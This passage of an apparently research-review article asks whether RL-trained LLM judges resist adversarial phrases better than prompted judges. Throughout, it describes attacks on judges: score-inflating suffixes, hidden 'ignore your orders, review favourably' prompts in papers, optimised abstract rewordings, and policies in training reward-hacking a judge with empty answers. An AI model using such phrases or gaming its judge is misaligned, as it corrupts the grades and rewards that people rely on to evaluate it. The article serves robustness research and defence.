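# Are Reinforcement-Learned Evaluators More Robust to Adversarial Phrases than Zero-Shot Judges?

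## What is being compared: kinds of judge and kinds of attack

An LLM judge is a large language model that reads work by a person or another model and returns a score, a preference, or a verdict of right or wrong. AI developers use judges to rank models on benchmarks and to supply the reward when training new ones. Schools and journals have also begun to use judges. *New AI tool helps teachers mark geography essays* (Tushara, 2026) describes Markly, a tool from Singapore's education ministry that helps teachers give feedback on essays. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (Gal, 2026) reports that models now help to screen manuscripts, assist reviewers and sort submissions for editors.

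All of these uses assume that a high score reflects good work. But *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2024) showed that adding a phrase of about four words to the end of a text could push some judges close to their maximum score, whatever the text was. The paper calls such a phrase universal because it works on many texts. The judges it tested were general-purpose models with a grading prompt and no training in grading. Developers have since trained models specifically to judge, lately by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and becomes more likely to give the ones that are rewarded. This training may help, since *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2026) notes in reviewing earlier work that fine-tuned judges are more robust to common biases, such as favouring the longer answer. But those biases are errors that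 turn up in ordinary material, and resisting them does not guarantee that a judge will resist a phrase that a person or a training process has selected because it works.

### Four meanings of "reinforcement-learned evaluator"

The expression can refer to four different things, and much confusion comes from running them together.

"Reinforcement-learned evaluator" sometimes means a scalar reward model, which reads a prompt and a response and outputs a single number. In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of responses, and developers fit the reward model to those comparisons by supervised learning. Reinforcement learning then trains another model, the policy, to write responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model is therefore used in reinforcement learning but usually isn't trained by it.

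The policy this process produces is a chat model, which anyone can prompt to grade answers. Such a judge has been trained with reinforcement learning, but the reward was for answers that people liked, not specifically for accurate grading.

A fine-tuned judge has learned from examples of judging. In the usual procedure, as Singh and colleagues describe it, developers start with questions and responses whose correct verdicts they know. A teacher model writes judgments, and developers sort these into correct and incorrect by checking them against the known verdicts. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the judge to imitate the correct judgments. Direct preference optimisation, a related method, trains it to prefer a correct judgment to an incorrect one.

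An RL-trained judge writes its own reasoning and verdict, and it earns a reward when the verdict matches the known one. It doesn't need a teacher's explanations. Of the four kinds of judge, only this one is trained by reinforcement learning directly for accurate verdicts, and it is the kind the question most naturally refers to.

A judge's name can be misleading about how it was trained. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-RLVR, a judge that appears in several robustness tests, "RLVR" stands for "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", in which rewards come from checking a response against a known answer. But *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explains that its developers made it by supervised fine-tuning on 160,000 examples. Its purpose is to provide rewards for that kind of reinforcement learning. A larger general-purpose model, acting as grader, produced the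 labels it was trained on, so its standard for a correct verdict also comes from a prompted judge.

A "zero-shot" judge is a model given a grading prompt, with no worked examples and no prior training on judging. It may still have had other training, and most chat models now used as judges have already been trained with human feedback. Raina and colleagues tested two such models, the chat version of Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, alongside FlanT5, which had only supervised training on instructions. Comparing "models trained with human feedback" with "zero-shot judges" would therefore put some of the same models on both sides. The testable contrast is between models with and without training in judging.

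Judges also differ in format. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju et al., 2026) defines a judge as a function of the samples to evaluate and a context that contains the instructions, the criteria and any examples. A judge gives a single sample an absolute score or verdict, picks the better of two samples, or ranks three or more. Some judges also see a reference answer. These choices affect how vulnerable a judge is, because a phrase that raises an absolute score does not necessarily win a pairwise comparison. It would therefore be unfair to compare a trained judge that chooses between pairs with a zero-shot judge that scores answers out of five.

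### Two attackers

One kind of attacker is an outside author, such as a student, a researcher with a paper to publish, or a developer entering a benchmark, who adds something to existing work to raise its score. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) documents one attempt. Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, searched a preprint for the word "Ignore" and found a tiny text box inside a figure, in exactly the same colour as the graph, instructing any AI reviewer to disregard its orders and review the paper favourably. The journal version of that preprint lacks the text box. Retraction Watch also reports that a paper published in *Computer Methods in Biomechanics and Biomedical Engineering* contained a hidden prompt. The publisher has since retracted that paper.

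Such prompts are instructions, which can only work on a model that obeys commands in the material it is grading. The phrases considered here don't need to contain a command. Some are strings of unrelated words and some are as short as a colon, so a filter that looks for instructions would miss them. Outside authors can also reword their text without adding a phrase, as Gal did with paper abstracts. These authors all have little information to work with, because they seldom know which model will do the grading and may get only one submission. A person may also read the work.

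The other attacker is a policy in training, and in this case nobody intends to cheat. The policy writes several answers to a question, the judge accepts some of them, and the training algorithm makes the accepted ones more likely. If the judge wrongly accepts an empty opening line, the policy produces such openings slightly more often, and each further mistake by the judge reinforces them. Zhao and colleagues discovered the problem when the policy's answers in one of their training runs shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted of openers such as "Solution" with no solution after them. The judge, a 72-billion-parameter general-purpose model, kept marking these answers correct even though it was given the reference answer.

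An outside author and a policy in training have nearly opposite strengths as attackers. An outside author can submit any string, including gibberish, but usually works without feedback from the judge. A policy submits thousands of answers to the same judge that rewards it. In the training runs in *AdvJudge-Zero* (Li, Wu and Liu, 2025), a small policy submitted 8,000 answers per run. But a policy can only find strings that it had some chance of writing. Li and colleagues measure this with perplexity, which is how improbable a model finds a text. The strings in their study have perplexities between 1 and 100. Strings from attacks that use a model's gradients (the internal signals that show which changes would raise the score) have perplexities of a million or more, and no policy would ever produce them by chance. A judge that accepts such gibberish could therefore still be a safe source of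 rewards, while one that rejects all of it could still ruin a training run by accepting blank answers.

### Tests and measures

An append test adds the phrase to an unchanged response and measures whether the score rises. It suits the outside author, who has to submit an essay or a paper and can only add to it. In a replacement test, the phrase is the entire response. This is closer to what a policy can do, since a policy is free to leave out the solution. Outside authors can also try replacement on a benchmark that no human checks. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) cites earlier work in which "null models", programs that return the same output to every question, achieved high win rates on some automatic benchmarks.

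Replacement is practical for researchers because the right verdict is always clear: a response that consists only of a colon, for example, can't be correct. Replacement also tends to produce more alarming results than the alternative. Li and colleagues treat it as a worst-case diagnostic and warn against reading its results as a measure of how often a policy would discover an attack. Measuring that requires training a policy against the judge and observing what it does.

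Tests also differ in where the phrase comes from. Researchers may write a short list by hand and use it on every judge. They may instead search for a phrase on one model, called the surrogate, and transfer it to others, as Raina and colleagues did when they found phrases on a small open model and used them on larger ones. Or they may run an adaptive attack, which searches afresh for phrases that work against the judge being tested, including any defence it has. Failing on a hand-written list is enough to show that a judge is weak, but passing shows only that it resists the phrases on that list. An adaptive attack is a harder test.

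For judges that give marks, the usual measure is score inflation, which is the average score with the phrase minus the average score without it. The score without the phrase is needed as a baseline because judges can be generous even when there is no attack. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) reports a study that found this. A judge that already gives 4.5 out of 5 to everything will look robust because its scores have little room to rise. Raina and colleagues also measure rank. If 16 summaries compete and only one carries the phrase, the attacked summary's average rank will be about 8.5 if the phrase has no effect and 1 if it always works.

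An average rise in ratings does not measure how many decisions change, and Gal reports both. Rewording raised one model's ratings by an average of 1.31 points on a ten-point scale, and the strongest attack succeeded about 38% of the time. The success rate depends a good deal on which papers are counted. It was above 50% among papers the AI reviewer had initially marked for rejection.

For judges that answer yes or no, the measure is the false positive rate, the share of wrong or empty responses that the judge accepts as correct. The denominator varies here too. Li and colleagues count only the cases in which the judge had correctly rejected the original wrong answer, so their rate excludes the judge's ordinary mistakes.

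The number of phrases can distort a comparison even more. Suppose that each of three phrases fools a judge on 30% of questions, so the per-phrase rate is 30%. Another way to score the same judge is to count a question as lost if any of the three phrases works. If the phrases succeed independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343, so the any-of-three rate is about 66%. In general, K independent phrases that each succeed with probability p give a rate of 1 − (1 − p)^K, which climbs quickly with K. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a 1% chance per attempt becomes 98% over 392 attempts.

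Real phrases are rarely independent. If the three all fool the judge on the same questions, the combined rate stays at 30%, and if they never overlap, it reaches 90%. Converting one kind of rate into the other therefore requires the question-by-question records. Li and colleagues report that their median phrase succeeded 30.3% of the time, while the any-of-K rate passed 90% in 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, with K as high as 936 in one of them.

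The relevant rate depends on the attacker. The any-of-K rate describes someone who can try every phrase on every question and keep whichever works. For a student with one submission, the rate of the single best phrase is a better measure. A policy in training is somewhere between the two. It makes many attempts, but it drifts towards habits that are rewarded across questions and cannot look up the right phrase for each one.

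### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Chouldechova and colleagues liken comparing mismatched success rates to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. A well-matched trial of judges would use three copies of one base model: one prompted as it stands, one fine-tuned on example judgments, and one trained by reinforcement learning on the same questions with the same known verdicts. Researchers would then attack all three equally hard, so any difference would be due to the training method. Most published comparisons fall short of this in some way.

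The four specialised judges in *AdvJudge-Zero* differ in several respects at once, most obviously in their base model. Li and colleagues say that comparing four such judges cannot separate the effects of training objective and architecture.

The effect of a judge's training data can be mistaken for the effect of its training method. Zhao and colleagues used ordinary supervised learning to train a very resistant judge, after adding 20,000 opening sentences, cut from longer solutions and labelled as wrong, to an existing training set. If they had used reinforcement learning on the same examples, readers might have credited the resistance to reinforcement learning.

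*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) reports that a judge's robustness is highly sensitive to both the prompt template and the choice of model. Zhao and colleagues gave all their general-purpose models one shared prompt and let each specialised judge keep its own. This is reasonable for testing judges as people actually use them, but the different prompts may account for part of any gap between the two groups.

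Every robustness figure must be accompanied by clean accuracy, the judge's accuracy on material nobody has tampered with. A judge that rejects everything has a false positive rate of zero but is useless. Training can make a judge somewhat more likely to reject correct answers, so a fall in false positives counts as progress only if the judge still accepts them.

Attacker effort is the hardest condition to meet. It includes the number of phrases, the number of queries, access to the judge's internals, and whether the search ran on the judge itself or on a stand-in. The main test in *AdvJudge-Zero* attacked the six general-purpose judges with strings found on those models, but attacked the specialised judges with strings transferred from other models. This difference favours the specialised judges. One of them, general-verifier, accepted none of the transferred strings on a dataset of competition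 mathematics. When Li and colleagues tried strings that imitate the formatting of a chat conversation, it accepted 32%.

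## How zero-shot judges respond to adversarial phrases

Raina and colleagues published the first study of universal phrases against zero-shot judges in 2024. The models they attacked are now several generations old, but their experiment is still a good place to start because they tested each phrase on other models as well as the one used to find it. They also covered both judges that score texts and judges that choose between two.

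### The 2024 experiment

The researchers used two collections of machine-written text that people had already rated. SummEval contains 100 passages with 16 summaries each, and raters scored every summary for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. TopicalChat contains 60 conversations with six possible replies each, which raters scored for coherence, continuity, naturalness and how engaging they were. In both collections, the average of the four ratings is the measure of overall quality.

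The researchers searched for phrases using FlanT5-xl, an open model with 3 billion parameters. They looked for up to four English words that, when added to the end of a text, would raise its score the most on average. The search used only two summaries for each of 20 passages, or two replies for each of 12 conversations. The researchers then tested the phrases on passages and conversations they had held back. They ran separate searches for absolute scoring, with marks from 1 to 5, and for pairwise comparison.

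For absolute scoring they did not simply read off the judge's mark. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and therefore to every possible mark. Multiplying each mark by its probability and adding up the results gives an expected score:

expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + 3 × P(3) + 4 × P(4) + 5 × P(5)

Adding a four-word phrase raised FlanT5's average score for the overall quality of SummEval summaries from 3.73 to 4.74. As a hypothetical example of such a shift, suppose a judge gives the marks from 1 to 5 probabilities of 0.04, 0.08, 0.22, 0.43 and 0.23. The expected score is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.66 + 1.72 + 1.15 = 3.73. If a phrase changes the probabilities to 0, 0.01, 0.04, 0.15 and 0.80, the expected score becomes 0 + 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.60 + 4.00 = 4.74.

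The expected score also helps an attacker search for adversarial phrases, because it rises with every small shift in probability toward a higher mark. In the example, the judge's most likely mark stays at 4 until 5 becomes more likely, so an attacker who saw only that mark would see no progress before then.

### Why marks are easier to inflate than comparisons

The two formats produced very different results on FlanT5. The table shows the effect of four-word phrases, with a separate phrase for each format and quality. Average rank makes the formats comparable, since a win probability and a mark out of five are in different units.

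| Texts and quality judged | Absolute score | Rank by absolute score | Chance of winning a comparison | Rank by comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval, overall | 3.73 → 4.74 | 8.5 → 1.03 of 16 | 50% → 51.3% | 8.5 → 7.96 of 16 |
| SummEval, consistency | 3.88 → 4.35 | 8.5 → 1.71 of 16 | 50% → 57.1% | 8.5 → 6.32 of 16 |
| TopicalChat, overall | 2.93 → 4.63 | 3.5 → 1.07 of 6 | 50% → 53.9% | 3.5 → 3.16 of 6 |

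With absolute scoring, scores barely reflected differences in quality between summaries once the adversarial phrase was added. The worst of the 16 summarising systems averaged 4.62 with the phrase, while the best averaged 3.79 without it. In comparisons, phrases found by the same kind of search gained a few percentage points at most.

Raina and colleagues suggest that to attack absolute scoring, an attacker only has to find an unfamiliar kind of input that the model happens to associate with high scores. In a comparison, the judge also sees a second text without the phrase, and the phrase has to make its own text win whatever the other text is.

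The researchers also considered whether comparisons held up because of how they handled the order of the texts. Judges tend to favour a text because of its position, so the researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results. The phrase therefore had to make the judge answer "A" when the attacked text came first and "B" when it came second. The researchers then fixed the attacked text in one position and searched for a phrase again. With the attacked text always first, the best phrase raised its chance of winning from 41.5% to 50.0%. With the text always second, the chance rose from 58.5% to 62.6%. These gains are not much larger than those in the table, so the averaging cannot be the main reason that comparisons held up. The researchers leave the rest of the explanation open.

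The adversarial phrases may have worked so well on FlanT5's absolute scores partly because those scores were only weakly related to quality to begin with. For overall quality on SummEval, the absolute scores had a rank correlation of 0.25 with the human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. FlanT5's comparisons matched the human ratings better, with a correlation of 0.55.

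Comparison also requires more calls to the judge. Ranking 16 summaries takes 16 calls if the judge scores each one, but 240 if it compares every pair in both orders. Comparison is not a complete defence either. *FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, 2026) cites earlier work in which optimised injected text made a judge select the attacker's response.

### Uneven transfer to other models

The researchers then tried the FlanT5 phrases, with mixed results, on three larger models: the 7-billion-parameter chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, and GPT-3.5. Adding four words to SummEval summaries raised Llama 2's average score for overall quality from 3.74 to 4.44, but lowered Mistral's from 1.92 to 1.83 and GPT-3.5's from 3.76 to 3.52.

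The effect also depended on the quality being judged and the length of the phrase. The phrase for consistency barely raised Llama 2's score, from 2.37 to 2.38. On TopicalChat, the first three words of a phrase raised GPT-3.5's average score from 2.57 to 3.61, but adding the fourth lowered it to 2.36. Raina and colleagues think longer phrases may fit FlanT5's quirks too closely to work on other judges. Without querying the real judge, an attacker wouldn't know that three words worked better than four.

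Mistral resisted the SummEval phrase, but its absolute scores on that dataset had a correlation of only 0.10 with the human ratings, so its resistance is not evidence of good judgment. A model that resists a phrase transferred from another model may also still be vulnerable to one found by searching on it directly. When the researchers ran the search directly on Llama 2, the attack worked at least as well as the transferred one.

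Llama 2's chat version and GPT-3.5 had both been trained on human preferences, yet short phrases still raised the scores both models gave. That training rewarded them for being good assistants, and it evidently did not make them disregard a few irrelevant words at the end of a summary. The experiment can't show whether it helped a little, because the models also differ in size, architecture and training data.

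### An early test of a fine-tuned judge

The main experiments in the 2024 paper involve only general-purpose models, but an appendix reports an attack on UniEval, a model fine-tuned to assess summaries by answering yes-or-no questions about them. Raina and colleagues searched for phrases on UniEval itself rather than reusing phrases found on another model.

The attack mostly failed against UniEval. Adding a four-word phrase lowered its average overall score from 0.80 to 0.73, on a scale up to 1. Coherence fell from 0.78 to 0.61, consistency stayed at 0.89, and only fluency rose, from 0.74 to 0.77. The researchers call UniEval significantly more robust than the zero-shot judges.

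This is the earliest evidence in favour of trained judges, but it is limited. UniEval and FlanT5 differ in their questions and scoring as well as their training, and the comparison covers only one fine-tuned model, one dataset and one search method. A more persistent search might have found phrases that this one missed. The researchers did not test an RL-trained judge. They also did not test putting worked examples in the prompt, which they mention in their limitations as a possible improvement.

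### Detecting odd phrases

The phrases from the 2024 search were strings of loosely related words that a careful writer would not put at the end of a summary. Raina and colleagues therefore tried to detect them by flagging any text whose perplexity, computed with the base version of Mistral, exceeded a threshold.

The measure of success was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that carry a phrase) and recall (the share of attacked texts that the filter catches). The best F1 for each phrase was between about 0.7 and 0.8. For comparison, a filter that flags everything would score 0.67, because half the texts in the test carried a phrase. One of the filters came close to flagging everything, with a recall of 99% and a precision of 54%.

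Attacks would presumably be much rarer in real use than in the study. The study's best result had 78.5% precision and 85.1% recall, which implies that the filter also flagged about 23% of the clean texts. At these error rates, if 10 essays in a batch of 1,000 carried a phrase, the filter would catch eight or nine of them and wrongly flag about 230 essays by honest students.

Raina and colleagues also acknowledge other researchers' argument that attackers can adapt to evade perplexity detection. Attackers could presumably do this by restricting the search to words that read naturally. The strings in *AdvJudge-Zero* already have low perplexity without any such effort.

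### Rewording a paper instead of adding a phrase

The most thorough recent study of prompted judges in a realistic setting tests AI peer reviewers, using attacks that contain no odd words to detect. Lin Li, Yarin Gal and colleagues changed only the abstracts of 100 papers. The main results cover 80 rejected conference submissions, half written by people and half by AI systems. The abstract made up about 3.5% of the text in these submissions. The reviewers were Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini, general-purpose models prompted with a conference's official review form.

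The attack rephrased the abstract without changing its meaning, wrote a new abstract from a summary of the paper, or exaggerated the paper's contribution. In each case, a language model produced several versions, an AI reviewer rated them, and the best version became the starting point for the next round. Most attacks tried only 20 versions, which took about five minutes and cost about a dollar per paper.

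AI reviews vary from one run to the next, so Gal and colleagues collected eight reviews of each paper before the change and eight after. They counted an attack as a success only if the average rating rose and the rise was statistically significant at the 5% level. By this standard, the best of the three strategies succeeded on about 38% of papers, or over 60% if any rise in the average counts. Taking the best of three inflates the rate somewhat. If rewording had made no difference, three independent tests at the 5% level would still have produced at least one false success on up to 14% of papers, though this is well below the observed 38%.

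The average gains of 1.31 points for Gemini and 0.88 for GPT include only successful attacks, so the average over all papers would be smaller. The attack was also less effective on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, where writing a new abstract succeeded on four papers (20%) with Gemini and one (5%) with GPT. Gal and colleagues suggest this is because those papers are about twice as long, so the abstract is a smaller part of what the reviewer reads.

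Rewording the abstract raised the ratings for soundness and contribution more than the rating for presentation, although the experiments and conclusions were unchanged. It is hard to see how a clearer abstract could justify a higher rating for soundness. Rewordings optimised for one model also worked on others, including the larger GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though less often.

Other studies also found that presentation can change AI reviewers' scores. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) revised the presentation of entire papers without changing their methods or results, and reports a success rate of 75.1% and an average gain of 1.21 points across three AI reviewers. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the reviewer, the average rating rose from 4.18 to 5.42. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found that a single rewrite by a language model is enough to raise scores, without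 any optimisation. It also notes that rewriting breaks no current conference policy, whereas most conferences forbid hidden instructions and reject papers that contain them. Even so, *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a July 2025 audit that found hidden instructions in 18 preprints.

A universal phrase takes effort to find once, after which anyone can paste it into any text, whereas the optimised rewordings are specific to one paper and each new paper needs a new search. But developers can block a known phrase or train a judge to ignore it, and there is no equivalent list of rewordings to block. Perplexity is little help in detecting rewordings, because Gal and colleagues found no obvious change in it for two of the three strategies and a slight increase for the new abstracts. The correct response to rewording is also less clear, since a judge should ignore four irrelevant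 words completely but give some credit for better writing. A training method that made judges immune to phrases could therefore leave them just as vulnerable to rewording.

King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. This does not show that AI reviewers are robust to adversarial phrases, because a reviewer can be that good on ordinary manuscripts and still give a higher rating to a paper whose author has optimised the abstract against it.

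### Phrases against the models of late 2026

Simple injected text works much less well on the strongest current models than on their predecessors. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that injection attacks succeeded between 25% and 46% of the time on two older models, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, when they acted as judges. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, 2026) found much less effect on newer models, but it used a different test, so the numbers are not directly comparable.

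Subramanian gave each judge pairs of responses, one better than the other, and appended a short note to the worse response. The note told the evaluator that someone had already checked the response and found it correct. The measure was the share of correct verdicts that the note reversed:

| Prompted judge | Correct verdicts reversed |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 1.1% |
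| GPT-5.6, without reasoning | 2.3% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, without reasoning | 77.3% |

The last of these is a small open model with 4 billion parameters, and its result shows that zero-shot judges vary enormously. A comparison of a trained judge with only a model like Qwen3.5-4B could easily show an improvement, but a comparison with Opus 5.5 would leave almost no room for one.

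The conditions favoured the judges, however. They were choosing between two responses, the format that was more robust in 2024, and were instructed to ignore any claims about grading. Claude Haiku 5.5 was right on 74.6% of the pairs without the note and 88.1% with it, which suggests that the judge treated the note as a reason to distrust the response. A meaningless phrase contains no claim, so a judge might have less reason to distrust it.

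The same judges changed their verdicts far more often when the manipulation was not addressed to them. Fake citations changed about 30% of their verdicts, even for Opus 5.5 with reasoning. Rewriting the better answer in an angry, fearful or sad tone reversed most verdicts. Subramanian had two models check that the rewrites kept the original substance, and removing the rewrites that failed hardly changed the results.

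All of these attacks used fixed text. Attacks found by searching can succeed more often. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that screen harmful requests. Direct injections and self-justifying phrases got past at most 6% of any system's blocks, but an adaptive search succeeded on 11 of 50 requests against GPT-6 Astra.

The 2024 experiment searched for one phrase that raises the marks of many different texts. None of these studies repeats that search on a frontier model. The most similar recent experiment attacks Jev, a commercial "typed decision model". Jev reads a text and a question with fixed answers and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. Developers use it for some of the same jobs as LLM judges, but it is a different kind of system.

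Liu and colleagues first tried common injections on Jev, such as commands to ignore its instructions, and none changed a correct answer in 10,240 paired tests. They then searched for short suffixes, guided by the probabilities Jev returned. These suffixes could not mention the subject of the question, so the right answer stayed the same. For each of ten datasets, they used ten documents to find one suffix, which on average flipped Jev's answer on 43% of the documents not used in the search. The rate ranged from 10% on some datasets to 67% on another. A neutral note of the same kind flipped no answers. One suffix also flipped between 90% and 100% of the answers on five other datasets with different questions.

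Tests with only the common injections would have made Jev look completely robust, and even that result depended on the task. When Subramanian used a version of Jev to choose between responses, the fixed note that hardly affected the frontier models reversed 23.3% of its correct verdicts.

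## What each training objective rewards, and what it leaves open

Most of the judges in these tests were not trained to judge, so they had never been penalised for giving credit to a meaningless phrase. Training can change that only if crediting such a phrase lowers the judge's score on its training examples. Whether it does depends on what the examples contain and on the objective, the formula that scores the judge's behaviour on each example.

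*Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a verdict as depending on each response's quality, its irrelevant attributes (such as tone or length) and the context. A judge is biased if its verdicts shift systematically when the irrelevant attributes or the context change but the quality does not. In these terms, an adversarial phrase is an irrelevant attribute that someone has chosen for its effect on the verdict. None of the four objectives below has a term for irrelevant attributes, so a judge learns to ignore such an attribute only if doing so happens to improve its score on the training examples.

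### The pairwise preference loss

Scalar reward models usually learn from human comparisons through this loss. If x is the prompt, y_w the response that people preferred, y_l the other response and r the model's score, the loss for a pair is

loss = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) converts the gap between the scores into a probability. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred response's score relative to the other's. The loss is 0.69 when the scores are equal, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2 points, and 0.007 when it leads by 5. A pair therefore has little left to teach once the model orders it confidently.

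The loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores. Suppose a phrase adds 3 points to any response that contains it. If both responses in a pair contain the phrase, the extra points cancel out, and the loss is the same as for a model that ignores the phrase. The same is true if neither contains it. The loss differs only when exactly one response has the phrase, and if that is usually the preferred response, training will push the model to score responses with the phrase higher. Ordinary preference data contain hardly any such pairs for an arbitrary string of words, so training does little to determine how that string affects the score.

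### Cross-entropy on labelled verdicts

A fine-tuned judge that writes its verdict as text usually learns through cross-entropy, the standard loss for language models. For an input x with the correct verdict v*, it is

loss = −log p(v* | x)

The loss is 0.11 if the judge gives the correct verdict a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. When the examples include a written explanation, the loss also has a similar term for each token of the explanation. If a judgment has 300 explanation tokens and one verdict token, 300 of the 301 terms depend on the wording of the explanation. The judge therefore learns to imitate its teacher's explanations, even when the teacher reached the right verdict for a bad reason.

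The objective constrains the judge only on material like its training examples. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four fine-tuned judges that did well on their own test sets, in some cases about as well as GPT-4. It then tested them on LLMBar, a benchmark whose adversarial sets pair a correct answer with a wrong one that looks better, for example because it is longer or more fluent. The fine-tuned judges chose the correct answer between 17% and 47% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 scored between 64% and 77%. These results show that a judge can do well on familiar material while relying heavily on appearances. They do not show that fine-tuning caused the weakness, because GPT-4 was a much stronger model to begin with.

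### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same form as the pairwise preference loss, but it compares two judgments of the same material, a good one (j+) and a bad one (j−). In place of a score, it uses the change in each judgment's probability since training began:

loss = −log σ(β log[π(j+ | x) / π₀(j+ | x)] − β log[π(j− | x) / π₀(j− | x)])

Here π is the judge in training, π₀ is the model it started from, and β is a constant that scales the changes. The judge learns whatever distinguishes good judgments from bad ones, which is usually whether the verdict is correct. If every judgment collected for a question has the correct verdict, the question drops out of the training data because there is no bad judgment to compare.

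Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, trained judges on the quality of explanations as well as on verdicts. They collected eight judgments of each pair of responses and rated the explanations on whether the claims were sound, covered the important points and supported the verdict. Where all eight verdicts were correct, they paired the best explanation with the worst. Compared with training on verdicts alone, adding about 3,000 such pairs raised accuracy from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench, which tests whether style misleads judges. A verdict counted as correct only if the judge gave it in both orders of the responses. The gain suggests that training on correct verdicts had left room for better reasoning.

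Developers normally collect the judgments before training starts, often from other models, so the bad examples may never include a weakness unique to the judge being trained.

### Reinforcement learning with a reward for the verdict

*S2J* (2025) gives the reward behind two early RL-trained judges, RM-R1 and RRM: 1 if the verdict matches the known label and 0 if it does not. A common training algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the judge answers each question several times and every answer receives an advantage:

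advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The algorithm makes every token in an answer with a positive advantage more likely and every token in an answer with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers in a group earn the same reward, the judge learns nothing from that question.

This reward does not directly assess the judge's reasoning. Sun and colleagues show that a judge's expected reward is its probability of giving the correct verdict, so two equally accurate judges earn the same reward however differently they reason. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) points out that with only two possible verdicts, even a random guess is right half the time. The algorithm then reinforces whatever reasoning came before the correct guess.

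Lucky or poorly reasoned verdicts appear to be common. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared judges' explanations with those of human annotators. Roughly 20% to 30% of correct verdicts came with flawed explanations, and the figure was 44% for one version of RM-R1. Correct answers with flawed reasoning were rare when models solved mathematics problems, where it is hard to reach the right answer by accident.

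### J1: a judge trained by reinforcement learning

*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used this kind of reward to train judges at Meta, starting from chat models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. The reward requires a known verdict, which is easy to get for mathematics but not for an open-ended request such as writing a story. The researchers therefore constructed pairs of responses in which one was deliberately made worse.

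For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response in each pair was a solution that reached the wrong answer. For 17,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a model altered each request and then answered the altered version, so the worse response was fluent but answered the wrong request. The 22,000 pairs required no human preference labels.

J1 mainly targets position bias. The training data include each pair in both orders, and in one version the judge is rewarded only if its verdict is correct both times. The prompt also includes an instruction to ignore response length and assistant names, but the reward has no separate term for either.

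There is also a pointwise version, which reads one response at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. It trains on the same pairs and gets the reward if it scores the better response higher. Because it never reads the two together, their order can't affect its scores, but it can give both the same score.

The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter judges on PPE Correctness, a benchmark of responses with checkable answers. EvalPlanner is an earlier judge that uses the same base model and training pairs but was trained with DPO.

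| Judge | Correct in both orders | Verdict changes with order (or scores tie) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted Llama, pairwise | 30.2% | 44.1% |
| EvalPlanner, pairwise | 37.3% | 25.7% |
| J1, each pair in one order | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| J1, each pair in both orders | 39.1% | 36.8% |
| J1, rewarded for consistency | 43.9% | 28.7% |
| Prompted Llama, pointwise | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| J1, pointwise | 53.8% | 9.4% |

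Training J1 on both orders of each response pair made almost no difference to its position bias until the reward depended on judging both orders correctly. Reinforcement learning can therefore reduce a particular bias when the reward depends on avoiding it. It was not clearly better than DPO at this. EvalPlanner, which was trained with DPO, changed its verdicts with the order slightly less often than the best pairwise J1, but it was less accurate.

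The pointwise version may have replaced one weakness with another. In Raina and colleagues' experiment, phrases raised a response's score far more easily than they made it win a comparison. J1's pointwise reward also depends only on which response scores higher, so the judge gets the same reward for scores of 9 and 8 as for scores of 9 and 1. A phrase that raised every score by the same amount would not reduce the judge's reward in training.

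Whitehouse and colleagues tested J1 on five benchmarks: PPE, RewardBench, JudgeBench, RM-Bench and FollowBenchEval. None of them uses adversarial phrases. RM-Bench is the most relevant because it tests resistance to style. At 8 billion parameters, the prompted model scored 54.0% on RM-Bench, EvalPlanner 68.1% and J1 73.4%. At 70 billion parameters, the scores were 69.5%, 82.1% and 82.7%, respectively.

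These results come close to a well-matched comparison of training methods. They suggest that training a model to judge helps a good deal with style, and that the choice between DPO and reinforcement learning matters much less, at least for the larger model. Adversarial phrases could be different, because the procedure for making J1's training pairs never adds irrelevant words to a response or replaces it with a bare opening line.

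### How much reward a rare phrase is worth

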